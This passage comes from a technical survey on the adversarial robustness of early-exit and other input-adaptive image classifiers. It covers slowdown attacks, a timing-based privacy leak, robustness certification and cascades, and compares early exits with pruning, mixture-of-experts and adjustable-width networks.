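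Whether losing the savings matters depends on what the operator has used them for. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* lists several relevant conditions, including how much spare time the system has, whether requests share a machine, and what happens when an answer arrives late.

On a shared server, the attack can affect people who send ordinary images. Suppose the server runs the three-exit AlexNet, whose average cost was 0.44 of the full computation, and is busy 80% of the time. If an attacker slows a share $p$ of the images, the load becomes

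$$0.8 \times \frac{0.44(1-p) + p}{0.44}$$

which reaches 1 when $p$ is about 0.2. Beyond that point, images arrive faster than the server can process them, and the queue keeps growing. An attacker who sends their own images doesn't even need to keep the perturbations small, unless the operator inspects them.

The effect on battery life depends on how much of the device's energy goes to classification. If that share is normally a fifth, and an attack raises the computation for each image from 44% to 100% of the full amount, total energy use rises by about 25% and battery life falls by about a fifth.

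For deadlines, the worst case matters more than the average. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, a six-exit VGG-16 on a graphics processor took 0.41 milliseconds to reach the first exit and 1.96 to reach the last. Even under attack, every image would meet a two-millisecond deadline, but any image that went past the second exit would miss a one-millisecond deadline. The range can be wider in networks that skip layers. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) found that SkipNet's running time could vary 13-fold between skipping and running all its blocks.

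### Capping the computation

An operator can rule out the worst case by forcing every image to stop at a chosen exit, regardless of the network's confidence. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* distinguishes limits on the work that enters a compute-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. For an early-exit network, the cap has to apply before the next block runs, because discarding late answers would not recover the computation.

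How much a cap on depth lowers accuracy depends on how many images normally go past it. In the illustrative case where three exits use 30, 60 and 100% of the full network's compute, a cap at the second exit limits every image to 60%. Only 9.2% of clean images went past this exit in Teerapittayanon and colleagues' AlexNet, so a cap could lower clean accuracy by at most 9.2 points. In their ResNet, 44.7% did, so the possible loss is much larger. In both networks, the images that went past the second exit were the ones it was unsure about.

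A cap can make label attacks easier too. The network would return the second exit's label at any confidence, so an attacker would no longer need to make that exit confidently wrong. Applying the cap only when the server is busy would protect accuracy at other times, but an attacker who can overload the server could then decide when accuracy drops.

Vision transformers offer a measured example of caps, although they save computation by dropping the tokens for unimportant image patches. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks that make the network keep more tokens. DeSparsify perturbs each image separately, while SlowFormer pastes the same small patch onto every image. The table gives the share of the saved computation that each attack took away under three token-dropping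 methods.

| Method | DeSparsify | SlowFormer | DeSparsify with a token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| ATS | 73% | 60% | 5% |
| AdaViT | 43% | 40% | 4% |

SlowFormer also lowered accuracy by about 77 points, while DeSparsify lowered it by about one point or less. The cap limits the number of tokens in each block to the average on a set of clean images, and drops the least useful tokens when an image exceeds that limit. Goyal and colleagues report the computation for these tests but not the accuracy, which a cap at the average would reduce. Against SlowFormer, adversarial training with a pool of patches reduced the attack's effect on A-ViT from 100% to 34%.

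### Cleaning the image first

Another approach is to remove the perturbation before the network runs. In *MOAT*, Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) resize each image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, smooth it with a median filter, and compress it as a JPEG. They tested this against DeSparsify attacks on ATS, using 500 ImageNet images and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. Savings are relative to the same transformer without token dropping.

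| Images | DeiT-Small saving | DeiT-Small accuracy | DeiT-Tiny saving | DeiT-Tiny accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.4% | 83.5% | 34.8% | 79.0% |
| Attacked | 12.4% | 65.1% | 16.9% | 55.4% |
| Attacked, with MOAT | 28.2% | 73.7% | 31.4% | 64.8% |
| Clean, with MOAT | 30.5% | 76.5% | 34.1% | 67.4% |

MOAT restored most of the saving and added less than 1% to the computation, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7 points for DeiT-Small and nearly 12 for DeiT-Tiny. At these settings, a plain DeiT-Tiny was more accurate on clean images than DeiT-Small with MOAT (78.8% versus 76.5%) and used less computation (1.23 billion FLOPs versus 3.16 billion). The plain DeiT-Tiny also drops no tokens, so it has no saving to attack. A gentler setting of MOAT kept DeiT-Small's clean accuracy at 79.1%, but the attack then removed 12.1% of the saving instead of 7.5%.

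The attacks in these tests also did not account for MOAT. Goyal and colleagues argue that random resizing and JPEG's rounding make attacks that do so difficult, but there are known ways around both. An attacker can average the gradient over many random sizes and use a smooth approximation of the rounding on the backward pass. Until someone tries this, masked gradients remain a possible explanation for part of the restored savings.

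Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe DefQ, an earlier defence designed for early-exit networks. It coarsens each image in the camera's processing hardware, using settings derived from a statistical analysis of DeepSloth images. It worked against DeepSloth, but its effect on other slowdown attacks is unknown. Hong and colleagues suggested flagging users whose images continue past the early exits unusually often, but did not test this.

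### Reading private information from the running time

An attacker can also use the running time to learn private information. *Weaponizing the Exit* describes how a cloud provider could learn private facts about users' images even when special hardware hides the images and predictions from it. The provider still supplies the network and can time each answer.

The provider chooses a property, such as whether a photograph shows a white man, and trains the network to send images with that property to a particular exit. The provider trains that exit to give high confidence on images with the property and low confidence on all others, and trains earlier exits to do the reverse so that the chosen images don't exit too soon. The property need not be related to the network's task.

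On average across ten properties in four image datasets, 79% of the images that stopped at the chosen exit had the property, and the attack found 71% of all images that had it. For white men in a set of face photographs, the figures were 96% and 79%, although only 14.5% of the photographs showed them. Accuracy on the main task fell by at most 1.3 points, and in most cases the network was about as fast as before, so a user would have little reason to suspect an attack.

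The paper tests two defences against this attack, both on CIFAR-10 images with greyscale as the hidden property. When the network is confident about an image, the first defence lets it stop early only with a certain probability. The second adds a random delay, which the paper simulates. Both made the property harder to infer but reduced the speedup. Making every image take as long as the slowest one would completely hide which exit an image took, but users would wait as long as they would for the full network.

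## Can the robustness of a network that chooses its exit be proved?

The robustness of an early-exit network can be proved, but the largest one that anyone appears to have verified has about 34 million parameters, and each successful proof took about 25 minutes. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. A network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly with a certificate, and at most its accuracy under attack. For an early-exit network, the proof has to cover the exit rule as well as the exits.

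### Computing a certificate

Interval bounds track the lowest value $l$ and the highest value $u$ that each unit could take under any allowed perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the rule for layer $k$ (ignoring constant terms), where $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones:

$$l^k = W_+^k\, l^{k-1} + W_-^k\, u^{k-1}, \qquad u^k = W_+^k\, u^{k-1} + W_-^k\, l^{k-1}$$

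Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value must lie between $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$. Carrying such bounds through to the output gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for cat is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change. The bounds are often too wide because they combine the lowest $a$ with the highest $b$, even if no image produces both. The excess usually grows with depth, so an image can be robust without being certified.

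Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, state the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved for this vote in 2019:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The radius limits the perturbation's L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a CIFAR image, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of just under 3/255 to every colour value. The two probabilities are estimated from random samples,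 so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

Smoothing uses only the labels that a classifier returns, so *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls it model-agnostic. One can therefore smooth a whole early-exit network, and the certificate covers the exit rule automatically. The drawback is that each answer requires running the network on many noisy copies of the input. If a certificate takes 1,000 copies and each uses 44% of the full computation, as clean images did in the three-exit AlexNet, one answer takes as much computation as 440 ordinary runs of the backbone. That is still less than the 1,000 runs a smoothed backbone needs, provided that noisy copies stop as early as clean images. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over all the copies, not to the label from a single run.

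### Certifying only the exit that answered

A simpler plan is to run the network, see which exit the image takes, and certify the label at that exit. In an invented example, the threshold at exit 1 is 0.9, and interval bounds prove that exit 1 gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.70 under every allowed perturbation.

| Image | Exit 1 (cat, dog, frog) | Exit 2 (cat, dog, frog) | Stops at | Label |
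|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 if it ran | Exit 1 | Cat |
| Perturbed | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | Exit 2 | Dog |

The certificate for exit 1 is correct, since exit 1 always scores "cat" highest. But the perturbation lowers exit 1's confidence below 0.9, so the network moves on to exit 2, which the certificate doesn't cover, and returns "dog".

### Two sufficient conditions

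To repair the certificate, one needs bounds on the confidence at each exit. Let $\underline{s}_k$ and $\overline{s}_k$ be lower and upper bounds on the confidence at exit $k$ over all allowed perturbations, and let $\tau_k$ be its threshold. A perturbed image can stop at exit $k$ only if exit $k$ can reach its threshold and every earlier exit can fall short. The exits that might be used are therefore

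$$A = \{k : \overline{s}_k \ge \tau_k \ \text{ and } \ \underline{s}_j < \tau_j \ \text{ for every } j < k\}$$

with the first requirement dropped for the final exit. Loose bounds can add exits to $A$ that no perturbation reaches. This makes a certificate harder to obtain but never false.

A sufficient condition for robustness is that every exit in $A$ gives the clean image's label under every allowed perturbation. Every perturbed image stops at an exit in $A$, so the network returns the same label. In the example, $A$ contains both exits, and the certificate fails because exit 2 can predict dog. If exit 2 always gave cat a probability above 0.5, the certificate would succeed.

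The other condition fixes the exit. If the clean image stops at exit $k$, it requires

$$\underline{s}_k \ge \tau_k \quad \text{and} \quad \overline{s}_j < \tau_j \ \text{ for every } j < k$$

so that $A$ contains only exit $k$. At an early exit with a threshold above 0.5, the label then needs no separate proof. As an image changes gradually, an exit's top class can switch from cat to dog only at a point where the two tie, and there neither has a probability above 0.5. The bound rules out any such point. The final exit has no threshold, so its label does need its own certificate.

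Proving that the exit stays fixed within the radius also rules out slowdown attacks there, because the image always uses the same layers. The condition on labels does not rule them out. But a fixed exit is hard to prove for images near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, an image with a clean confidence of 0.93 can lose only 0.03 before its exit changes. Adversarial training may make labels easier to certify, but it also makes exits less confident, which may make exit choices harder to certify.

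*CertMoE* (2026) uses a similar pair of conditions for language models that send each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. It can require the chosen experts to stay the same, or only to remain within a larger certified pool.

### What the proof costs

An operator who certifies a test set before deployment runs the certification only once, and the network then runs at its usual speed. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that certifying each new input during use, by contrast, requires a very efficient certifier.

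Interval bounds are among the proof methods that need the least computation. Tracking the middle and half-width of each interval takes about two network passes. Suppose the three exits again take 30, 60 and 100% of the full computation, and an image stops at the first. Classifying it takes 0.30 of a full pass, and proving that its exit cannot change takes another $2 \times 0.30$, for a total of 0.90. If the image might instead reach the final exit and the proof has to cover the label given there, the bounds must go through the whole network, and the total is $0.30 + 2 \times 1.00 = 2.30$.

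An ordinary run of the backbone takes 1.00 unit of compute, so in the second case the proof adds more compute than the early exit saves. But both totals are below the 3.00 units needed to run the backbone with its own interval certificate. Early exits can therefore reduce the compute needed for certified predictions, mainly when the proof can stop at the exit the image takes.

### False certificates in cascades

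Researchers had already published a certificate with this kind of gap for cascades, which are ensembles of separate networks. A cascade runs its classifiers in a fixed order, each with its own certifier. It returns the label of the first classifier that can certify its answer, or the last classifier's label if none can. It resembles an early-exit network that exits on a certificate instead of a confidence threshold. The researchers counted the cascade's answer as certified whenever the classifier that supplied it could certify it.

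Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every individual classifier's certificate is true. For example, suppose the input is a single number and the radius is 1. The first classifier returns "dog" above 0 and "cat" below, and the second always returns "cat". At 0.5, the first classifier returns "dog" but has no certificate, because its boundary is only 0.5 away. The second is certified, so the cascade returns a certified "cat". At 1.5, which is within the radius, the first classifier is 1.5 away from its boundary and gets a certificate, so the cascade returns "dog" and its certificate at 0.5 is false.

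The certificate at 1.5 also covers the original point, so the first classifier must already have disagreed with the cascade there. Mangal and colleagues use this in their attack, CasA, which targets only the classifiers that disagree with the cascade on the clean image, plus the last one, which can answer without a certificate. For each target, PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the target certify a wrong answer and leaves every earlier classifier without a certificate. Running the certifiers at each step is slow, so the attack raises the target's confidence in the wrong label and pushes the earlier outputs towards equal probabilities. An attack on a network that exits on a confidence threshold needs nearly the same objective.

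They tested cascades of two to seven networks, which another group had trained and released. The table shows some of the results for L-infinity limits.

| Dataset and limit | Best single network, certified (%) | Cascade, claimed certified (%) | Cascade under CasA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
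| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6 | 28.3 | 23.8 |

On MNIST at 0.1, the attack succeeded on 89% of the images that the cascade had supposedly certified. In the full results of Mangal and colleagues, 7 of 15 cascades, all seven on MNIST, had lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best single network, although the paper says this was almost always the case. The CIFAR-10 cascades all stayed above that level, but a stronger attack might bring them below it. For one MNIST cascade, running the real certifiers inside the attack, instead of the substitute that needs less computation, lowered accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%.

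Mangal and colleagues also describe a voting scheme whose certificate is sound. Within the radius, only classifiers without a certificate can change their labels, so the winning label cannot change if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one other class. For example, three certified votes for cat are enough against one certified vote for dog and one uncertified vote. If this rule were applied to exits, the network would no longer reduce computation, because every exit and its certifier would have to run. The scheme also works best when the classifiers are robust on different but overlapping sets of images, which is less likely when they share layers.

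### Certifying the selection step

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, included the choice of network in the proof. Their architecture, ACE, combines a small network trained to be certifiable with a large, accurate core network. A selector $S(x)$, equal to 1 or 0, decides which one answers:

$$F(x) = S(x)\,F_{cert}(x) + (1 - S(x))\,F_{core}(x)$$

The selector can be a separate network or a threshold on the entropy of the small network's output. With the entropy rule, ACE works like a two-exit network whose exits share no layers. The small network's answer is certified only if no allowed perturbation can change the selector's output $S(x)$ from 1 to 0 or change the small network's label. This adds a separate check on the label to the fixed-exit condition.

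On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, ACE had 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Earlier certified methods lost much more clean accuracy for a similar level of certification. Images that go to the core network have no guarantee. The instructions for eth-sri's *ACE* code recommend against trying to certify the core networks, because they are large and were not trained for it.

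Horváth and colleagues extended the design to ImageNet with randomized smoothing. The certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the small network's radius. In the table, a higher entropy threshold sends more images to the certifiable network. The last two columns use an L2 radius of 1.0.

| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy (%) | Sent to certifiable network (%) | Choice certified (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
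|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 | 62.8 | 39.2 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 42.2 |

With a threshold of 0.1, 13 of the 45 points are lost because the choice of network is not certified at this radius, and fewer than 4 more because the label is wrong or uncertified. At this setting, the hard part is proving that the image stays with the same network.

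Both versions use the selector to preserve clean accuracy, not to save computation. According to Horváth and colleagues, smoothing takes so many runs that even a much larger core network adds negligible computation.

### Formal verification of early-exit networks

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, verified networks with ordinary confidence thresholds. They used alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines bounds tighter than plain intervals with a search that splits difficult cases into smaller ones. It won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

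Their basic method runs a query for each exit and each wrong class to check whether some perturbation meets the attacker's success condition for threshold rules. By their count, a network with two early exits needs up to 19 queries for ten classes and 199 for a hundred. Two shortcuts reduce the work. If the correct class always keeps a probability above $1 - \tau$ at an exit, no wrong class can reach the threshold there, so one query replaces the separate ones for each class. If the correct class always stays above $\tau$, every image that reaches the exit stops there with the right label, and the proof can end. In the cat example, the lower bound of 0.70 is enough for the first shortcut but not the second, so the verifier would have to continue to exit 2.

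The second shortcut can greatly reduce the number of combinations to check in the worst case. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and a verifier may have to consider every combination of these states. Six layers of 100 units have $2^{600}$ combinations, but if the proof ends after two layers, there are only $2^{200}$.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Mean time per proof, basic | Mean time per proof, with shortcuts |
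|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 layers | MNIST | 1.5 million | 13 s | 1.1 s |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.6 million | 57 s | 7.3 s |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 409 s | 43 s |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 33.8 million | None finished | 1,532 s |

These times are for images that the verifier proved robust within the limit of 30 minutes per image. Finding a counterexample took seconds. The networks were trained without adversarial training and are much smaller than the most robust CIFAR-10 models, which have hundreds of millions of parameters.

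Exits made proofs faster. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the total verification time for robust images fell from 1.55 hours without exits to 0.37 hours with them. The comparison may slightly overstate the speedup, because Elboher and colleagues split the backbone's queries the same way as the early-exit network's, which may not be the fastest way to verify a backbone.

The exit choice was often stable. The verifier proved robustness for 39 images that normally stopped at the ResNet-18's first exit, and 37 of those proofs also ended there. The share among all images is probably lower, because this sample includes only images that the verifier could prove robust, some at very small radii. For LeNet-5, every counterexample the verifier found was at the first exit. It checks that exit first, but in all those cases a confident early mistake was enough to fool the network.

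Networks that were easier to verify were not necessarily more robust. Elboher and colleagues measure robustness as the share of images proved robust among those with a definite result. By this measure, LeNet-5 was most robust without exits, and lower thresholds made it less robust. They also report that a ResNet-18 was more robust with its only exit after the first block instead of the second, but the earlier exit mainly helped the verifier finish. Out of 420 images, it gave 36 more proofs and 37 fewer undecided cases, while the number of images with counterexamples rose only from 108 to 109.

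The hardest test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with 25 images at each radius. At a radius of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the verifier found counterexamples for 20 images on the network with exits and reached no result for the other five. At 0.001, it proved that network robust on 14 images in about an hour, but had proved none for the backbone without exits when it reached the two-hour limit. However, 0.001 is only about a quarter of the smallest change an image file can store, so a proof at that radius doesn't cover any altered image file.

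## Is early exiting better than other ways of making a robust model cheaper?

Nobody appears to have shown that early exiting is better than other ways of reducing a robust model's computation. In the closest test, on a small CIFAR-10 network, early exits gave 0.3 points more robust accuracy than a compressed network that used almost the same computation, and over two points more than a simpler form of pruning. But the most robust CIFAR-10 model uses over 600 times as much computation as that small network. An operator can already save nearly 80% of that computation by choosing a smaller published model that is about two points less robust.

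### What a fair comparison requires

The natural rival to an early-exit network is a smaller static network, which has one output and does the same computation for every image. Let $R_{static}(C)$ be the robust accuracy of the best static network that costs $C$ per image. Early exits are worth having if

$$R_{exit} > R_{static}(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}])$$

where $R_{exit}$ is the early-exit network's robust accuracy and $\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$ its average cost. Beating the backbone isn't enough, because the backbone costs more than $\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$ and a smaller static network might be just as robust.

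For a fair comparison, both networks need the same training data and the same kind of adversarial training. Each should be tested with an attack suited to it, and the attack on the early-exit network must account for the exit rule. The networks should also have similar clean accuracy, since adversarial training can lower it while improving robustness.

Few published comparisons come close to answering this question. The RDI-Nets use 27 to 34% less computation than their own backbones, and *NEO-KD* reports larger reductions relative to another early-exit network. Montello and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on early exits in computer vision, propose a standard evaluation template because the field has no shared benchmark. For this question, the template would also have to standardize the adversarial training and the attacks.

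### Pruning and ATMC

Hu and colleagues compared RDI-Net, their early-exit ResNet-38, with two kinds of compressed network on CIFAR-10. For the simpler kind, they pruned a ResNet-38 and then trained the remaining network against ten-step PGD. The pruned network used 49.38 million FLOPs per image, and its robust accuracy was more than two points lower than that of an RDI-Net that used 48.35 million. Its clean accuracy was also lower.

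The other rival was ATMC, a 2019 method from Gui and colleagues that optimises compression and robustness together.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | MFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC | 83.81% | 43.02% | 56.82 |
| RDI-Net | 83.79% | 43.32% | 57.81 |

The RDI-Net leads by only 30 of the 10,000 test images, and it used 1.7% more computation. Its score would also fall if an attacker chose the best of the nine attacks for each image. Variation between training runs could also affect the lead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each of their networks three times, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was typically 0.1 to 0.2 points. A lead of 0.3 points between two single runs is therefore close to a tie.

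ATMC also has practical advantages. It uses 56.82 million FLOPs on every image, while a slowdown attack could make the RDI-Net use 81.0 million. The RDI-Net must also store all of its backbone's weights.

Of the two rival methods, compressing the network first and defending it afterwards lost two points, while doing both together lost almost nothing. Earlier work that Hu and colleagues cite found that the relationship between size and robustness depends on the compression method, and that a smaller network is sometimes more robust. Beating one pruning method is therefore weak evidence that early exiting is better than pruning in general.

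Early exiting and compression can also be combined by adding exits to a compressed network. Hu and colleagues left this for future work.

### How much a smaller network loses

Chen and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, a network with half as many channels in each layer. The computation in a convolutional layer is proportional to the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so halving both cuts it to about a quarter. They also tested pruned networks and two mixture-of-experts networks, in which small routers select the channels that process each image. They trained all the networks adversarially with TRADES. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

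| Network | GFLOPs | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full width | 0.54 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Half width | 0.14 | 80.2 | 48.1 | 42.2 |
| Pruned | 0.14 | 80.5 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| Experts, ordinary training | 0.15 | 78.8 | 45.6 | 40.4 |
| Experts, AdvMoE | 0.15 | 80.2 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, full width | 5.25 | 83.5 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| Half width | 1.31 | 82.2 | 50.7 | 44.1 |
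| Pruned | 1.31 | 82.4 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Experts, ordinary training | 1.75 | 77.4 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| Experts, AdvMoE | 1.75 | 84.3 | 55.7 | 45.9 |

Cutting three quarters of the computation lowered the static ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and the WideResNet's by only one point. An early-exit version of that WideResNet would have little room to do better, because it would have to cut average computation by 75% and lose less than a point.

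Small networks can lose more robustness when their width is cut. Chen and colleagues also tested a DenseNet that takes 0.07 GFLOPs at full width, close to the 0.08 of Hu and colleagues' ResNet-38. Halving its width lowered its accuracy under PGD-50 from 44.5% to 38.1%. If the loss were proportional to the computation removed, a 27% cut would lower accuracy by about two and a half points, which is similar to what Hu and colleagues found for pruning. Early exits may therefore have looked good against pruning partly because the backbone had no spare capacity. Size doesn't fully explain the loss, though, since a VGG-16 with 0.31 GFLOPs lost only half a point under the same attack.

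### Choosing half of each layer

In Chen and colleagues' mixture-of-experts networks, each expert is a subset of the channels in one convolutional layer. A router uses the image's features to choose one expert in each layer, and the chosen experts form the image's path through the network. In the main experiments, each layer has two experts with half the channels each.

The router in this design chooses which weights process an image but not how many, so the design isn't quite dynamic inference. Because every image takes about the same amount of computation, an attacker can't slow the network down by changing an image's path.

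An attacker can still change the label in two ways, by sending the image down a bad path or by causing a misclassification on the path it takes. Chen and colleagues measured both on a ResNet-18. They first adversarially trained only the routers, keeping the other weights from ordinary training. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 37.6%, compared with 47.7% for an adversarially trained half-width network. On 76% of the attacked images, every router made the same choice as before the attack, but the network still returned the wrong label on more than half of those images.

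Training the other weights afterwards made the network as a whole more robust but the routers less robust, because the routers had learned to resist attacks on features that no longer existed. This explains why ordinary adversarial training, which updates all the weights at once, did worse than halving the network's width.

Their method, AdvMoE, alternates between the two sets of weights. Let $\phi$ be the weights of the routers, $\psi$ those of the rest of the network, and $L$ the TRADES loss. The method looks for

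$$\min_{\psi} L(\psi, \phi^*(\psi)) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\psi, \phi)$$

Each training step has two parts. The first attacks the network on one batch of images and updates only the routers. The second attacks it on another batch and updates only the rest of the network, so the routers keep adjusting as the network changes.

AdvMoE was more robust than the half-width network in all twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, by 0.6 to 6.5 points under PGD-50. It also beat the full-width network in nine of them. However, AdvMoE used 34% more computation than the half-width network on the WideResNet and 71% more on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16. On the CIFAR ResNet-18 it used only 7% more, and led by 2.9 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Among schemes that process different images differently, this is the closest result to a win at equal computation,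 and the margin is larger than the RDI-Net's over ATMC.

However, AdvMoE's lead over the full-width WideResNet fell from 4.0 points under PGD-50 to 0.8 under AutoAttack. A router switches abruptly between experts, much as an exit threshold switches between exits, so gradients may mislead attacks that follow them. AutoAttack may also miss some weaknesses.

RobustBench has two examples of such an error. MeanSparse adds a step that removes small variations in a network's features around their average. One of its two CIFAR-10 models scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% when the attacker replaced that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The other model's score fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. A similar drop of two or three points in AdvMoE's score would remove its lead over the full-width networks and perhaps over the half-width ones.

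Adding experts helped only up to a point. With ten experts per layer, or with many small ones, AdvMoE fell behind the full-width ResNet-18. The routers then had more paths to protect, and each had less capacity.

### Adding experts instead of removing channels

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) made ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 larger while keeping the amount of computation similar. They replaced single blocks or layers with several alternative copies, called experts, and a gate that chooses among them. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100 against seven-step PGD and tested them with PGD-20 and AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

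Replacing one block near the end of the network made it more robust without lowering clean accuracy. When the gate chooses one expert per image, computation stays nearly constant however many experts there are. But the best networks ran two experts per image, so they used more computation than the backbone. Adding experts also quickly increases the number of weights. The largest ResNet-18, with 32 experts, had about 23 times as many weights as the original and was less robust than the version with eight experts.

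The gate often ended up sending most images to a few experts, a failure called routing collapse. Experts that receive more images early in training improve faster, so the gate then sends them even more. One of the loss terms meant to prevent this did not work under adversarial training. The few experts that received most of the adversarial examples became unusually robust, and some were more robust alone than the complete network.

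That result favours the static option for an operator who wants a robust model with low computing requirements. Keeping only the best expert would remove the gate, the other experts' weights and one way of attacking the network. But the remaining network would be the same size as the original, so *Robust Experts* is better evidence about how to use extra weights than about how to save computation.

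### Letting the user choose the width

In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network whose amount of computation depends on the user's choice rather than on the image. The user sets the network to full, three-quarters or half width before classifying an image. The user also sets a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that shifts the network from clean accuracy towards robustness.

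During training, each image comes with a value of $\lambda$, which is both an input to the network and the weight of the adversarial loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{clean} + \lambda\, L_{adv}$$

The network therefore learns how to behave at each setting of $\lambda$. On SVHN, changing $\lambda$ raised one trained network's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 97.1% but lowered its robust accuracy from 62.2% to 37.3%.

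This worked only after Wang and colleagues gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for $\lambda = 0$ and one for all other values. These layers rescale features using their average and spread, which differ between ordinary and adversarial training. With a single set, the network tended to fit only one kind of image. A network with three widths needs six sets.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, the adjustable network was about as good as one trained for a fixed $\lambda$ with the same three widths. At three-quarters width, its most robust setting was 1.3 points more robust and 0.7 points more accurate on clean images. The adjustable settings added only 1.7% to the computation. Wang and colleagues dropped a quarter-width option because its robust accuracy was too low to be useful, although its clean accuracy was reasonable.

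The half-width network uses about a quarter of the full network's computation, and the three-quarters-width network uses about 56%. Attacking all three widths in training therefore takes $1 + 0.56 + 0.25 = 1.81$ times as much computation as attacking the full network alone. A max-average attack on seven evenly spaced exits takes 4 times as much.

Unlike an adjustable-width network, an early-exit network can give more computation to difficult images. But an attacker can't change the width, and each width is an ordinary static network that can be tested with unmodified standard attacks. An adjustable width may be more predictable for a device whose available computation changes with its battery level or workload.

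### Cascades and token dropping

A cascade runs a small network first and a large one only if the small one's confidence is low. The two share no layers, which may make attacks on one less likely to fool the other, but the large network must process the image from the start. With the half-width and full-width ResNet-18s, an image that needs both takes $0.14 + 0.54 = 0.68$ GFLOPs. If half the images stop at the small network, the average is 0.41 GFLOPs. An attacker who lowers the small network's confidence on every image can raise the average to 0.68 GFLOPs, 26% more than running the large network alone, whereas a slowdown attack on an early-exit network can add only the small amount of computation in the exits.

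Recent work on token dropping in vision transformers does not settle the comparison either, because Akkaya and colleagues did not adversarially train their network, and Goyal and colleagues studied slowdowns.

The schemes differ in who or what determines the computation, which matters once an attacker is involved.

| Scheme | What sets the computation | Most an attack can make it use | Weights stored |
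|---|---|---|---|
| Early exits | The image | Slightly more than the backbone | Whole backbone and exits |
| Pruning, ATMC | The developer | No change | Compressed network |
| AdvMoE | The developer | No change | Whole backbone and routers |
| Adjustable width | The user | No change | Whole backbone |
| Cascade | The image | Both networks | Both networks |
| Token dropping | The image | About the full transformer | Whole transformer |

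### From FLOPs to running time

Most of these comparisons count FLOPs, and an early-exit network can save many FLOPs without saving much time. Graphics processors are fastest when they process many images together. In the three-exit AlexNet, only 9.2% of clean images reached the final exit. In a batch of 32, however, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.092)^{32} \approx 0.95$$

If the program keeps the batch together, 95% of batches run through the whole network, which removes nearly all of the 56% saving. The program could instead remove images as they exit, but the later layers would process small batches, which use the processor less efficiently. It could also collect images that need the later layers from several batches, but this would delay their results.

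This problem is worse for robust networks because fewer of their images exit early. Expert networks have a related problem, since images in the same batch need different weights. A half-width network has neither problem. Pruning whole channels speeds up inference on ordinary hardware, but pruning scattered individual weights often doesn't.

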